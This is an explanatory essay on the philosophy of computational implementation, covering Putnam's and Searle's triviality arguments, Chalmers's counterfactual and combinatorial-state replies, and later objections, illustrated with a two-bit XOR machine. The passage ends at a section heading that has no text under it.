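# Which Physical Systems Count as Instances of a Computation

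## Algorithms, runs and the physical world

Computation is primarily a mathematical concept. Logicians can define an algorithm, prove that it always halts and count its steps without mentioning any physical object. But people also use the word for events at a particular place and time, such as a calculator adding two numbers, a server sorting a list or, on some theories of mind, a brain working out what to do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* asks how a physical system can perform a computation defined by an abstract formalism, and calls this the problem of computational implementation. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed one of the earliest accounts of it in the 1960s, and several rivals have followed.

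### Function, algorithm, program, run

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. Sorting, for example, pairs each list with the same list in order, without specifying how to produce it. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function, and one function usually has many. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) uses mergesort and quicksort as its example. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger on the other, and repeats the procedure on each side. Both produce the same sorted list. A program is a text that expresses an algorithm in a particular language, so mergesort in Python and mergesort in C are two programs for one algorithm. A run is what happens when a machine carries out a program on a particular input. It starts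 at a particular time, uses power and passes through a sequence of states, each reached from the previous one in a single step.

Of these four, the run is the most obviously physical, but programs have a physical side too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports the philosopher James Moor's view that no program exists without some physical realization, such as a flash drive, a hard disk or a piece of paper. So a disk storing a program and a chip executing it are both physical objects, and both have some claim to "contain" the algorithm.

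The distinction between algorithm and program is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise relation between programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. Starting from 21 and 6, the first version goes from 21 to 3 in one step, while the second passes through 15 and 9 on the way. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are two algorithms or one. If a programmer writes both versions for a Turing machine (a simple abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape), with the numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is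 to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. A later work with the same title (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs that compute the same function.

This matters for physical systems because the question "is this thing running algorithm A?" may have no answer merely because "A" is vague. Fixing a level of detail in advance, by listing the states and giving a rule for every step, avoids this problem. Any remaining vagueness is then in the relation between the abstract machine and the physical system, which is the relation of interest.

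Programs and runs can both have copies, and the distinction between types and tokens helps to tell the copies apart. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines a note to his daughter that contains the word "remember" once and the word "homework" three times. The note has two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens. C. S. Peirce, who introduced the terms in 1906, described tokens as instances of their type. For example, a page may have twenty instances of the English word "the".

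A program text is a type, and a file containing it on a particular disk is an instance of the text. A run is also a type if "run" means a particular sequence of states, and each physical process that goes through that sequence in the right way is an instance of the run. "An instance of the program" can therefore mean a file or a process. Here, an instance of a computation is a process, a particular stretch of physical activity that counts as a run. The hard part is saying what "in the right way" requires.

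### A two-bit machine

A finite-state machine is about the simplest thing that computes. It has a finite list of internal states, a list of possible inputs and a list of possible outputs, together with a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and the output that goes with it. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a machine so small that anyone can run it by hand. Its state consists of two bits, x and y. At each tick it receives one input bit, u, and updates itself by the rules

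x' = y

y' = x XOR u

where the prime marks the new value. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two bits differ and 0 when they match. Both updates happen together, from the old values. The output at any time is simply x.

Suppose the machine starts in state (0,0) and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. At the first tick the new x is the old y, which is 0, and the new y is 0 XOR 1, which is 1. The state is now (0,1). The whole run goes as follows.

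| Time | State (x,y) | Output | Input received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0,1) | 0 | none |

The outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. We can derive the function algebraically. If the machine starts in (0,0), it outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of the inputs from two, four, six and so on ticks earlier were 1. At time 4, the relevant inputs, from times 2 and 0, are both 1, so the output is 0. A clerk could compute the same function by keeping a full list of inputs and counting back through every second entry. That would be a different algorithm, and it would need more paper the longer it ran, whereas the machine never needs more than its two bits.

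The machine has four states and two possible inputs, so it has eight transition rules. The run above uses only three of them, one of them twice, and the machine is never in the state (1,1). The other five rules made no difference to the run. Much of the disagreement about implementation is about whether a physical system must also obey those five rules to count as having run this machine.

### Mapping and implementation

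A chip with two memory cells has a voltage in each cell, which varies continuously. We find the two-bit machine in the chip by grouping the voltages into low and high, then assigning 0 to low and 1 to high. The second step is a mapping, a rule that assigns computational states to physical states.

A mapping only labels the chip's physical states, and the chip's behaviour under those labels must also match the table. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, makes this a causal requirement. For every rule of the machine, if the system is in a physical state that maps to the rule's old state and receives an input that maps to the rule's input, this must reliably cause it to enter a state that maps to the new one and produce the matching output. For the two-bit machine, this means eight conditional statements about the chip must be true, including the five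 whose conditions never arose during the run. Where the machine's state has several components, as (x,y) does, Chalmers also requires each component to correspond to an independent element of the system, most naturally a separate region, and the two cells satisfy this.

Kanai and Ma likewise insist that the match hold across the machine's whole range of inputs and perturbations, because otherwise someone could derive the correspondence from a single recorded run after the fact. Putnam's early account required only that the physical states, under some mapping, follow one another as the computational states do, a condition that a warming rock can meet.

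Implementation also differs from simulation in the everyday sense, because a program can simulate a physical system without that system computing anything. A climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its variables as pressures and temperatures, and nobody concludes from this that the storm is running a program.

### Nine candidates

The chip at work is an easy case, and most people would say the same of the rock, with the opposite verdict. The difficulty lies in what comes between. All of the following have some connection to the run from (0,0) with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1:

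- A chip with two memory cells, switched on, that updates itself by the two rules as the inputs arrive.
- The same chip with its clock stopped at time 2, so that the cells hold (1,0) and nothing changes.
- A disk on which someone has saved the program text.
- A sheet of paper with the table of the run printed on it. Such a record of the states that one run passed through is a trace.
- A film of the chip's indicator lights during the run, which a projector shows at the original speed.
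- A lookup table that stores the right output for every possible history of inputs and retrieves it without working anything out. For histories of up to four inputs it needs 31 entries; for up to twenty it needs more than two million.
- An emulator, which is a general-purpose computer that holds a description of the two-bit machine in memory and follows it to work out each next state.
- Two chips of the same design that start together in (0,0) and receive the same inputs at the same ticks.
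- A rock in the morning sun, whose five successive temperatures an observer has labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1).

These cases are doubtful for different reasons. The paused chip has the right structure but no activity. The film has activity, and the lights on the screen come on in the right order, but a different input would change nothing in it. The lookup table responds correctly to different inputs but may contain nothing that corresponds to y. With the emulator, it is unclear whether the two-bit machine is running or only the program that imitates it. The two chips clearly compute, but it is unclear whether they count as one instance, because there is a single course of states, or two, because there are two pieces of silicon.

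### Three kinds of matter

The same question arises if one starts with the physical world and looks for the computation in it. A room might contain the chip, running on a desk beside the disk and the printed sheet. The constituents of the run are the pieces of matter whose states are among the states of the process. Other matter holds a stored description, a structure from which a reader could recover the machine or its history. The desk and the air are unrelated matter. Anyone who knows computers can sort the room this way at a glance.

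A physical ontology does not specify which systems count as instances of a computation. In philosophy, the term refers to an account of the world's basic contents, such as particles, fields or the cells of a grid, and of the laws by which they change. A complete description of a room containing a computer chip would give the position of every particle and the strength of every field. One could use it to predict what the chip will do next, but it would not include programs among the room's contents.

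The Game of Life, a toy universe invented by the mathematician John Conway, illustrates the point. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, and one rule fixes a cell's next state from its present state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on. Certain patterns of cells, called gliders, appear to crawl across the grid. As *The Existence of Software* explains, the cells stay put and a higher-level object moves, much as a message moves across a scoreboard while the bulbs stay in place. Researchers have shown how to build universal computers out of such patterns, so the two-bit machine could run there. Suppose that it does, and that motionless blocks of cells elsewhere on the grid encode its program. The grid's rule refers only to cells, their neighbours and whether they are on or off, so it applies to the machine and to the blocks in exactly the same way.

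The division need not be arbitrary. Fundamental physics has no term for rivers or kidneys either, yet there are facts about where rivers run. But someone has to supply a test for the division, stated in terms of things that physics does contain, such as states, transitions and effects. The definition of implementation is only part of such a test, because it applies to a system whose boundary someone has already drawn. If we draw the boundary around the whole room, including the desk and the air, then the room implements the two-bit machine, because the mapping can ignore everything except the two cells.

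The same object can be both a constituent of a computation and a stored description of it. When an ordinary computer runs a program, the operating system copies the program's text from the disk into memory, and the processor fetches its instructions from that copy throughout the run. The copy describes the computation and also helps to bring about every step.

### What depends on the answer

Much of the interest in implementation comes from the philosophy of mind. Chalmers identifies two theses at the base of computational cognitive science. The first is that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind, and the second is that computation provides a general way to explain thought and behaviour. Both assume that there is a fact about which computations a system implements. Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system implements every computation. Frances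 Egan points out that any computational explanation of cognition would then be trivial. Worse, the first thesis would imply that a rock has every mind that a computation can produce. A computational theory of mind therefore has content only if there is a test for implementation that brains pass and rocks do not.

If some such theory is true, counting minds means counting instances. If the two chips in step were instead two brains, or two computers running the same conscious program on the same inputs, we would have to ask whether there was one subject or two. A similar problem arises in cosmology. *Law without law* (2017) raises the possibility that the universe is so large that it contains many copies of every observer, and the question of how anyone could then assign probabilities. An observer who wonders which copy she is needs to know what counts as a copy, and the number of copies depends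 on whether stored descriptions of her are included.

The question also matters in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. If an agent's choice is the output of an algorithm, the same output will appear wherever else that algorithm runs on the same inputs, and under some theories the agent should consider all of those places when it chooses. Suppose each of the two chips opens a door when its output is 1. The algorithm's output then determines whether both doors open. An agent following such a theory has to know where its algorithm is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, builds that problem into the theory. Its agents have joint hypotheses about computations and physical states, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines roughly which computations the physical universe executes. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes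 the metaphysics behind the approach as the view that whether something exists depends only on whether the universe instantiates a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. An agent with that view needs to know whether a lookup table can instantiate a computation, because the answer affects which systems it is choosing for.

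## Matching physical states to computational states

The simplest test for implementation requires only a suitable mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of an automaton. An automaton is an abstract machine, such as the two-bit one. The system implements the automaton over some stretch of time if we can map its physical states to the automaton's states so that, whenever the system passes from one physical state to another, the automaton's table leads from the first corresponding state to the second. *Computation in Context* (2024) calls this the simple mapping account, and the philosopher Paul Schweizer traces it to Putnam.

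The test is attractive because its conditions are clear and involve no observer, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*. Whether a mapping of the right shape exists doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Cognitive science needs this independence, because if a brain's computations depended on how someone chose to describe the brain, explaining minds by computation would mean explaining minds by other minds. The problem with the test is that mappings are very easy to find.

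### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam showed how easily physical states can be matched to computational states. He claims to prove that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof, which relies on surprisingly little physics.

An open system is not shielded from its surroundings, so light, gravity and vibration keep reaching it. Almost everything is open, including a rock. A system's maximal state is its complete physical state at a given moment. Putnam assumes that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state at two different times, because radiation from natural clocks keeps acting on it. He calls this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. Chalmers has a small doubt about it, since signals from several sources might cancel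 out and let a system return to an earlier state. But he doesn't press the objection, because a proof that covered only systems that never repeat a state would still be a strong result.

We can divide the rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the collection of all the maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second, and so on up to s₇. The rock is in s₁ whenever its maximal state belongs to that collection, and likewise for the others. Since the rock never repeats a maximal state, no maximal state belongs to two collections, and the rock goes through s₁ to s₇ in order.

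Suppose the two-bit machine has a constant input of 0 and starts in (0,1). The rules give x' = 1 and y' = 0 XOR 0 = 0, so the next state is (1,0). From (1,0), they give x' = 0 and y' = 1 XOR 0 = 1, so the machine returns to (0,1) and alternates between these two states forever, like the automaton in Putnam's example. Over seven intervals, it is in (0,1) during the odd-numbered ones and in (1,0) during the even-numbered ones, so we group the rock's states in the same way. We define a as the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇ and b as the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then map a to (0,1) and b to (1,0).

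| Interval | Rock's state | Group | Machine's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | a | (0,1) |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | b | (1,0) |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | a | (0,1) |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | b | (1,0) |
| 12:04–12:05 | s₅ | a | (0,1) |
| 12:05–12:06 | s₆ | b | (1,0) |
| 12:06–12:07 | s₇ | a | (0,1) |

The rock goes from a to b and back exactly as the machine goes from (0,1) to (1,0) and back, so it passes the simple mapping test. The same method works for any rock and any automaton. We list the states that the automaton's table leads through, label each time interval with one of them, and group the intervals that have the same label. A longer run only needs shorter intervals. The rock in the morning sun, with its five labelled temperatures, was another example of this method.

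Putnam also wanted the transitions to be causal. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in state a, and knew the boundary conditions (roughly, everything acting on the rock from outside), could work out that the rock would go into state b. Chalmers objects that this being has too much information, because it knows the outside influences during the next interval as well as the present one, and once those are fixed the next state follows trivially. For a to cause b, the conditions in one interval must be enough, given the laws of nature, to bring about the state in the next.

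An obvious objection to these groups is that the members of a have nothing in common except their place in our table. Chalmers does not pursue this. He doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out these groups, and the line must be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Sprevak adds that physicists and engineers group unlike states all the time. A rock can have the same total thermal energy under countless arrangements of its molecules, and a single state of a PC can correspond to different signals in different components. So if something is wrong with Putnam's groups, it cannot just be that they are disjunctive (of the form "s₁ or s₃ or ..."). Philosophers have proposed several limits on grouping, but none has won general acceptance.

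Some critics also complain that Putnam's states vary with time. Chalmers thinks this is a misreading. Putnam uses the clock times only to pick out certain maximal states, and they play no role after that. If the rock somehow returned to one of the maximal states in s₁ at midnight, it would then be in state a.

### The pail and the wall

Other versions of the argument rely on the amount of activity in ordinary matter. In 1978 the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised the example of a pail of water in the sun. Currents rise and sink in it, small organisms breed, and there is so much microscopic activity that some of it might, for a short while, match the functional organization of a human being. If a mind requires only the right organization, the pail would have a mind for as long as the match lasted.

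Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall was bound to have the same structure as the program. Sprevak retells the example with Microsoft Word and notes that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion. Searle concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physics and depends on an observer's interpretation.

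These arguments are easier to resist than Putnam's. One can reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern exists, and even if it does, a smaller or simpler object might not have enough internal activity to contain it. Putnam's construction produces the mapping explicitly and works for any system, however small, that never repeats a state. It also extends to things that are hardly objects, such as the changing shape of a falling leaf's shadow, an example from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025).

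### States and inputs that did not occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched the computation only to what the physical system actually did, and that implementation also requires a match with what the system would have done in other circumstances. He raises two separate objections.

One problem is that the transitions that did occur are not reliable. The rock went from a to b at 12:01 only because of everything acting on it at the time. If one more photon had struck it, or if it had been a trillionth of a degree warmer (Sprevak's examples), it would have left its actual path. Since a and b contain only maximal states on that path, the rock would probably have been in neither.

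Chalmers's other objection concerns the rules that the run did not use. Starting in (0,1) with a constant input of 0, the two-bit machine uses only two of its eight rules. If the input at 12:00 had been 1, the machine would have gone from (0,1) to (1,1), since x' = 1 and y' = 0 XOR 1 = 1. No state of the rock corresponds to (1,1), and no event in its surroundings counts as an input of 1. We could call a tap with a hammer an input of 1 and assign (1,1) to some unused state of the rock. But then a tap would have to send the rock from any state in a into that particular state, and there is no reason to think it would.

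In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the rules are read this way, every rule about (1,1) is true of the rock, because the rock is never in a state that maps to (1,1). Chalmers means the kind of conditional that a law of nature supports, which can be false even when its condition never occurs. He credits Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton. Any system that implements the automaton will go through (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) under these conditions, but a system can go through that sequence without implementing the automaton.

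This fits how people treat ordinary computers. A device that gives the right answers to the sums somebody happened to type in is an adder only if it would also have answered other sums correctly. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* observes that computers are generally useful only because they are reliable in this way.

Putnam had anticipated a slightly different reply about counterfactuals. The philosopher David Lewis analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, which he determined by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam objected that similarity between worlds is even vaguer than the notion of implementation it would help to explain. Chalmers answers that his conditions do not require comparing worlds. They require that the system go into state b whenever it is in state a, however it got there, in the same sense that two massive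 bodies attract each other whatever the circumstances. A regularity that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual surroundings, would not count as a law.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements a trace of a finite automaton, meaning the sequence of states it passes through in a single run. He gives up the stronger claim that every open system implements every finite automaton. To simplify the argument, he replaces Putnam's rock with an idealized machine that counts upwards without end. The replacement works because the argument needs the rock only to number the moments. Whether the weaker claim threatens computational accounts of mind depends on whether rules that go unused during a run can make a difference to a mind. Tim Maudlin had already questioned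 whether they can, with an argument best discussed alongside recordings.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers found that physical systems can very easily meet the counterfactual conditions for implementing a computation. Many philosophers had thought these conditions were enough to determine which systems implement a computation, and Sprevak notes that Chalmers himself had at first presented them that way.

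Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, and meets all the counterfactual conditions for doing so. A clock, in his sense, is a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with arbitrarily many settings that stays at its current setting.

The two-bit machine with a constant input of 0 is such an automaton. It has four rules, one for each state. We have seen that (0,1) and (1,0) lead to each other. The state (0,0) leads to itself, because x' = 0 and y' = 0 XOR 0 = 0, and (1,1) leads to itself, because x' = 1 and y' = 1 XOR 0 = 1. So the states form three separate loops, and a dial with three settings can keep them apart:

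| Dial setting | Odd clock readings | Even clock readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 2 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 3 | (1,1) | (1,1) |

Suppose the rock has a watch strapped to it, and a scratch in one of three places serves as the dial. The scratch is in the first place, so the rock and watch alternate between (0,1) and (1,0). An extra photon would not change this, because the watch would keep ticking. If the scratch had been in the third place, the system would have been in (1,1) and stayed there, as the table requires. All four conditionals are true, although the system never enters two of the four states.

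The general proof works the same way. We follow the automaton from its starting state and assign successive clock readings at dial setting 1 to the states it passes through. If that leaves some states out, we pair one of them with the first clock reading at setting 2 and continue until none are left. The last clock reading also needs a successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states. He does not find this unrealistic, and he thinks most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial already.

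So Putnam's conclusion survives in a slightly weaker form. Chalmers attributes this to the choice of automaton. If a machine takes no input, each state has exactly one successor, so its states form one or a few chains that each end in a loop. We wouldn't expect such a simple structure to capture a mind. A wind-up toy or a videotape of a person's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but neither could have gone through a different sequence. Chalmers thinks cognition requires the ability to do so. Somebody who is blind, deaf and paralysed still has this ability, because their brain would respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex. In such a case, we should draw the boundary for inputs further inside the body.

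### Adding inputs

When a machine takes inputs, its next state depends on the input as well as the current state. The two-bit machine goes from (0,1) to (1,0) if the input is 0 and to (1,1) if it is 1. The watch moves to the same next reading in both cases, and one combination of reading and dial setting cannot map to two different states, so a clock and a dial are not enough to implement the machine.

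Whether a physical system implements an automaton depends a lot on what counts as an input or output. Sprevak distinguishes a weak and a strong requirement. The weak one requires only some mapping from events at the system's boundary to the automaton's inputs and outputs. This changes very little, because a thin layer around the rock is itself an open system, and we can group its states as freely as those of the interior. The strong one requires inputs and outputs of a particular physical type, such as key presses and printed characters, so Searle's wall does not implement a word processor, because nobody can type on it.

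Putnam accepted that people cannot assign inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. For automata with inputs, he claimed only that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that pattern, whatever happens inside the system. Chalmers raises the same objection as before, because Putnam's proof again matches only one history. But he finds that the narrower claim holds, counterfactuals included, for any system that contains a dial and what he calls an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs.

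The clerk who computed the two-bit machine's function by keeping a full list of the inputs had an input memory. If the machine starts in (0,0), we can map the empty list to (0,0), the list "1" to (0,1), the list "1, 0" to (1,0), the list "1, 1" to (1,1), and every other list to the state the machine would reach after those inputs. Whichever input the clerk adds next, the new list maps to the machine's next state. The notebook therefore follows all eight rules, including those that a given run never uses, and no dial is needed because every state can be reached from (0,0). By this test the clerk is running the two-bit machine, even though counting back through every second entry looked like a different algorithm.

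The list contains everything the machine keeps track of, so one might accept that conclusion. Chalmers gives an example where it is harder to accept. One automaton outputs 0 for every input. Another works out whether its input is a prime number, then outputs 0 either way. The two always give the same output for the same input, so it follows that a device that always outputs 0, together with a dial and a record of its inputs, implements the prime-tester, although nothing in it tests for primes.

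The same reasoning applies to people. Any two people who would behave the same way in every situation would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and had a dial in their pocket. A theory that identified minds by their automata would then be hard to tell apart from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

Chalmers has another argument for the same conclusion that doesn't involve cameras or dials. By a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. If we assume that structure beyond what produces the behaviour is irrelevant to a mind, then only the simpler automaton matters, and systems with the same behaviour always have the same mental life. To avoid this conclusion, we must reject either that assumption or the idea that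 automata of this type describe minds.

Chalmers considers requiring that the mapped states be causally relevant to what the system does, which would exclude the clerk's list or the camera if they have no effect on it. He is not sure that this would work. In a machine that always outputs 0, for example, even the most elaborate internal calculation makes no difference to the output. He changes the type of automaton instead.

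### Machines with separate parts

So far, "(0,1)" has only been a name for a state, and every mapping above would work just as well if the machine's four states were called North, South, East and West. In Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton, the comma separates components of the state. Each component has its own range of values, and the table specifies how its new value depends on the old values and the input. Chalmers requires an independent element, in its own region, for each component. The chip's two cells meet this requirement, but the rock with its watch does not, because it has a single combined state for x and y.

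The number of conditionals grows exponentially with the number of components. The two-bit machine has eight. A machine with 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ states, more than 10³⁰, and needs at least one conditional for each state, or two if it has a one-bit input.

These figures are less decisive than they look. Chalmers allows shorter conditionals where a component depends on only a few others. In the two-bit machine, the new x depends only on y, which gives two conditions, and the new y depends on x and u, which gives four, so we can check six conditions instead of eight. If each bit of a 100-bit machine depends on three others, there are eight conditions per bit and 800 in all, and the 10³⁰ longer conditionals follow from them. An automaton whose 2¹⁰⁰ states had no parts would have as many transitions as the 100-bit machine, but if it took no input, a clock and a dial with enough settings would satisfy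 every one.

The test is hard to pass because it must still hold when the states of the parts are recombined. If we combine the physical state the first cell has when the machine is in (1,0) with the physical state the second cell has when the machine is in (0,1), the chip must behave as the table requires for (1,1). Arbitrary labels will almost never meet this requirement.

Chalmers tries to cheat his own test and finds that he can, but only with a system that grows enormously. Suppose that each of two regions has its own input memory, so that contents a and b become "a, u" and "b, u" when the input u arrives. This fails because the first region's new state has to depend on the second region's old state, and the first region has no record of it. Each region therefore has to copy the contents of both, so that each becomes "a, b, u". Every combination of contents then leads to a new and unique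 result, which we can label however the table requires. But the contents at least double in length at every tick, and after 100 ticks they are more than 10³⁰ times longer. With three components, as in Chalmers's example, they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, and the system soon outgrows the known universe. An automaton that described a brain would have far more components, so the system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second.

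He concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex combinatorial-state automaton does so because it has the right kind of causal structure. He admits that the physically impossible systems are counterexamples to his definition, because they would satisfy every condition and yet do not seem to be running the computation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or some version of causal relevance, and leaves the details to others.

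### Sprevak's objections

Sprevak finds three shortcomings in the finished account, and the most serious concerns triviality. He argues that nearly all the protection against it comes from requiring each component to be an independent element of the system. Without that requirement, a list of components is only a notation. For example, the formula 2ˣ × 3ʸ turns the two-bit machine's states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) into the single numbers 1, 3, 2 and 6 without losing information or changing the transitions. Conversely, given any labelling of the rock and watch, we can declare that x is 1 whenever the label is (1,0) or (1,1), which gives the system a "component" x with no corresponding physical part. Chalmers makes the same point, which is why he insists on separate regions.

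Sprevak thinks that separate regions are the wrong way to define independence, because real computers can work without them. Some early machines stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, where only the timing distinguished one item from another. A system could also use different frequencies in the same place, as radio stations do. Modern computers move data around in memory while a program runs.

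Suppose the clerk writes the inputs from even-numbered ticks in the left column of his notebook and those from odd-numbered ticks in the right. At even times, x is 1 if the left column contains an odd number of 1s, and y depends in the same way on the right column. At odd times, the columns swap roles. The two components are independent, since altering one column doesn't change the other, but neither has a fixed region, so Chalmers's wording excludes the clerk. For data that moves around in memory, Chalmers suggests either a more flexible condition or a two-stage definition, in which the system implements a more complicated automaton that stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the original one.

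According to Sprevak, separate regions are not sufficient either. Suppose we choose several adjoining regions of the rock. Each is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem each implements any automaton. If we count whatever crosses the borders between them as inputs and outputs in the weak sense, the regions together implement the combinatorial-state automaton. For the two-bit machine, we could divide the rock in half and label the seven successive states of the left half 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for x and those of the right half 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 for y. Each component now has its own region, and the rock again goes through the run.

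This does show that dividing a system into regions achieves nothing by itself. Sprevak adds that it is not hard to extend the result to transitions that did not occur, but he does not carry out the extension, and the dispute depends on it. For the counterfactual conditions to hold, the next state of the left half would have to depend in the right way on the state of the right half, for every combination of the two. Chalmers's calculation suggests that a system without the proper structure can meet this requirement only by growing at every tick, which rocks do not do. So Chalmers can still hold that separate regions and counterfactual conditions work in combination, even though each fails alone. But he lacks a definition of independence that admits the mercury tube and still excludes groupings like "x is 1 whenever the label is (1,0) or (1,1)".

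Sprevak also doubts that the account is general enough. Chalmers proposes to handle other types of computer by translating them into combinatorial-state automata. Sprevak accepts that the translation can preserve the inputs and outputs but denies that it preserves the method. A Turing machine, for example, has a tape that holds data and a head that controls what happens to the data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head must pass every square in between. In the translation, head and tape become entries in one long list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. We could add markings to the list to restore the lost distinctions. But other designs, including quantum computers and several models in cognitive science, need different markings, and Sprevak does not see how one formalism could accommodate them all. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single definition of implementation.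 It matters less if we have already specified the machine and its components, as with the two-bit machine, and want to know whether a particular object is running it.

Sprevak's remaining objection is that a mapping pairs physical states with mathematical ones, so mathematical objects seem to have to exist before anything can compute. He concedes that the same difficulty arises elsewhere, but he thinks it unfair of Chalmers to exclude representation from his account because it is obscure and then rely on another obscure relation. This objection is weaker than the others, because physicists also use numbers to state the masses of rocks, and nobody concludes from the uncertainty about what numbers are that rocks have no definite mass.

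Sprevak thinks we should explain independence in terms of what the parts of a system represent, though he acknowledges that this raises new difficulties. In his view, it is easy to find an account that meets any two of three demands but hard to find one that meets all three. The demands are that the account be clear, block the triviality arguments, and mention nothing mental.

### A bucket with a lamp

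Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes his article *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009) as discussing and extending arguments by Hinckfuss, Lycan, Putnam, Searle and Chalmers. These arguments all pose a dilemma for functionalism, the view that what makes a state mental is its causal role, whatever it is made of. Either a functional description is true of any complex system, or it only describes behaviour.

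His own argument combines disjunctive groupings with additional equipment for input and output. Suppose we want a bucket of water to be the two-bit machine. A stir with a spoon counts as an input of 1, and a tick without stirring counts as 0. The water is extremely complicated, so we can suppose that each history of stirring leaves it in a different microscopic condition. We then group those conditions by the state the machine would have reached, as with the clerk's lists. The bucket still has no output, so we attach a lamp that comes on whenever the water is in one of the conditions grouped under x = 1. The bucket with its lamp now responds correctly to every sequence of inputs. Since we have not altered the water, it seems to have already had the right internal organization and lacked only an output.

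To come on at the right moments, the lamp would need a detector that could tell apart an astronomical number of microscopic conditions, and something in the detector would have to specify which of them count as x = 1. As a matter of engineering, then, the lamp seems to do the computing. But a functionalist who holds that any physical states can play a functional role, provided that they stand in the right causal relations, cannot say this, because within that theory the groupings in the water qualify just as the voltages in a chip do. Godfrey-Smith thinks that functionalists can resist the argument, but only if they partly give up the popular idea that functional descriptions are autonomous, meaning independent of facts about the underlying physical states.

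### How many automata are left

Even under the strictest of these tests, a system implements more than one computation. Chalmers points out that everything implements an automaton with a single state, and that one computer can run several programs at once. He grants Searle that an observer may choose which of these descriptions to use, but each is objectively true or false of the system. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, considers a harder case, in which one system implements several complex automata simultaneously. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers expects two minds in a powerful computer that runs two suitable AI programs, and proposes to ascribe a mind to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. Shagrir thinks simultaneous implementation undermines the claim that computation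 is enough for a mind.

If some surplus is unavoidable, we can still ask how large it is. A defender of the counterfactual conditions can argue that they exclude nearly everything, even if they do not exclude enough to satisfy a critic of functionalism.

A system with N distinct physical states and two possible inputs has 2N combinations of state and input. Each combination could lead to any of the N states, so there are N²ᴺ possible transition tables. The system's causal structure is fixed, so we can only relabel its states. Under the counterfactual test, each labelling yields at most one table, and there are only N! ways (N × (N−1) × ... × 1) to give N states N different labels. With four states there are 65,536 tables and 24 labellings, so the system implements fewer than one in 2,700 of the four-state automata. With ten states the proportion is less than one in 10 trillion, and it keeps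 shrinking as N grows.

This is a good answer to the claim that a physical system implements every automaton of its own size. It is less helpful with automata much smaller than the system. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign four labels to the states of a thousand-state system, but still only 65,536 tables, so counting alone cannot rule out any four-state machine. Rocks, notebooks and buckets of water all have far more states than the two-bit machine, and the constructions with clocks, dials and input memories rely on that difference.

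The calculation also does not necessarily narrow each system down to one computation or a handful, because a vanishing fraction of an enormous number can still be enormous. It applies to a system that already has N distinct states and a fixed set of inputs. A rock's physical states are continuous, so someone must first specify which ways of dividing them are legitimate.

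## Limits on how physical states may be grouped and labelled

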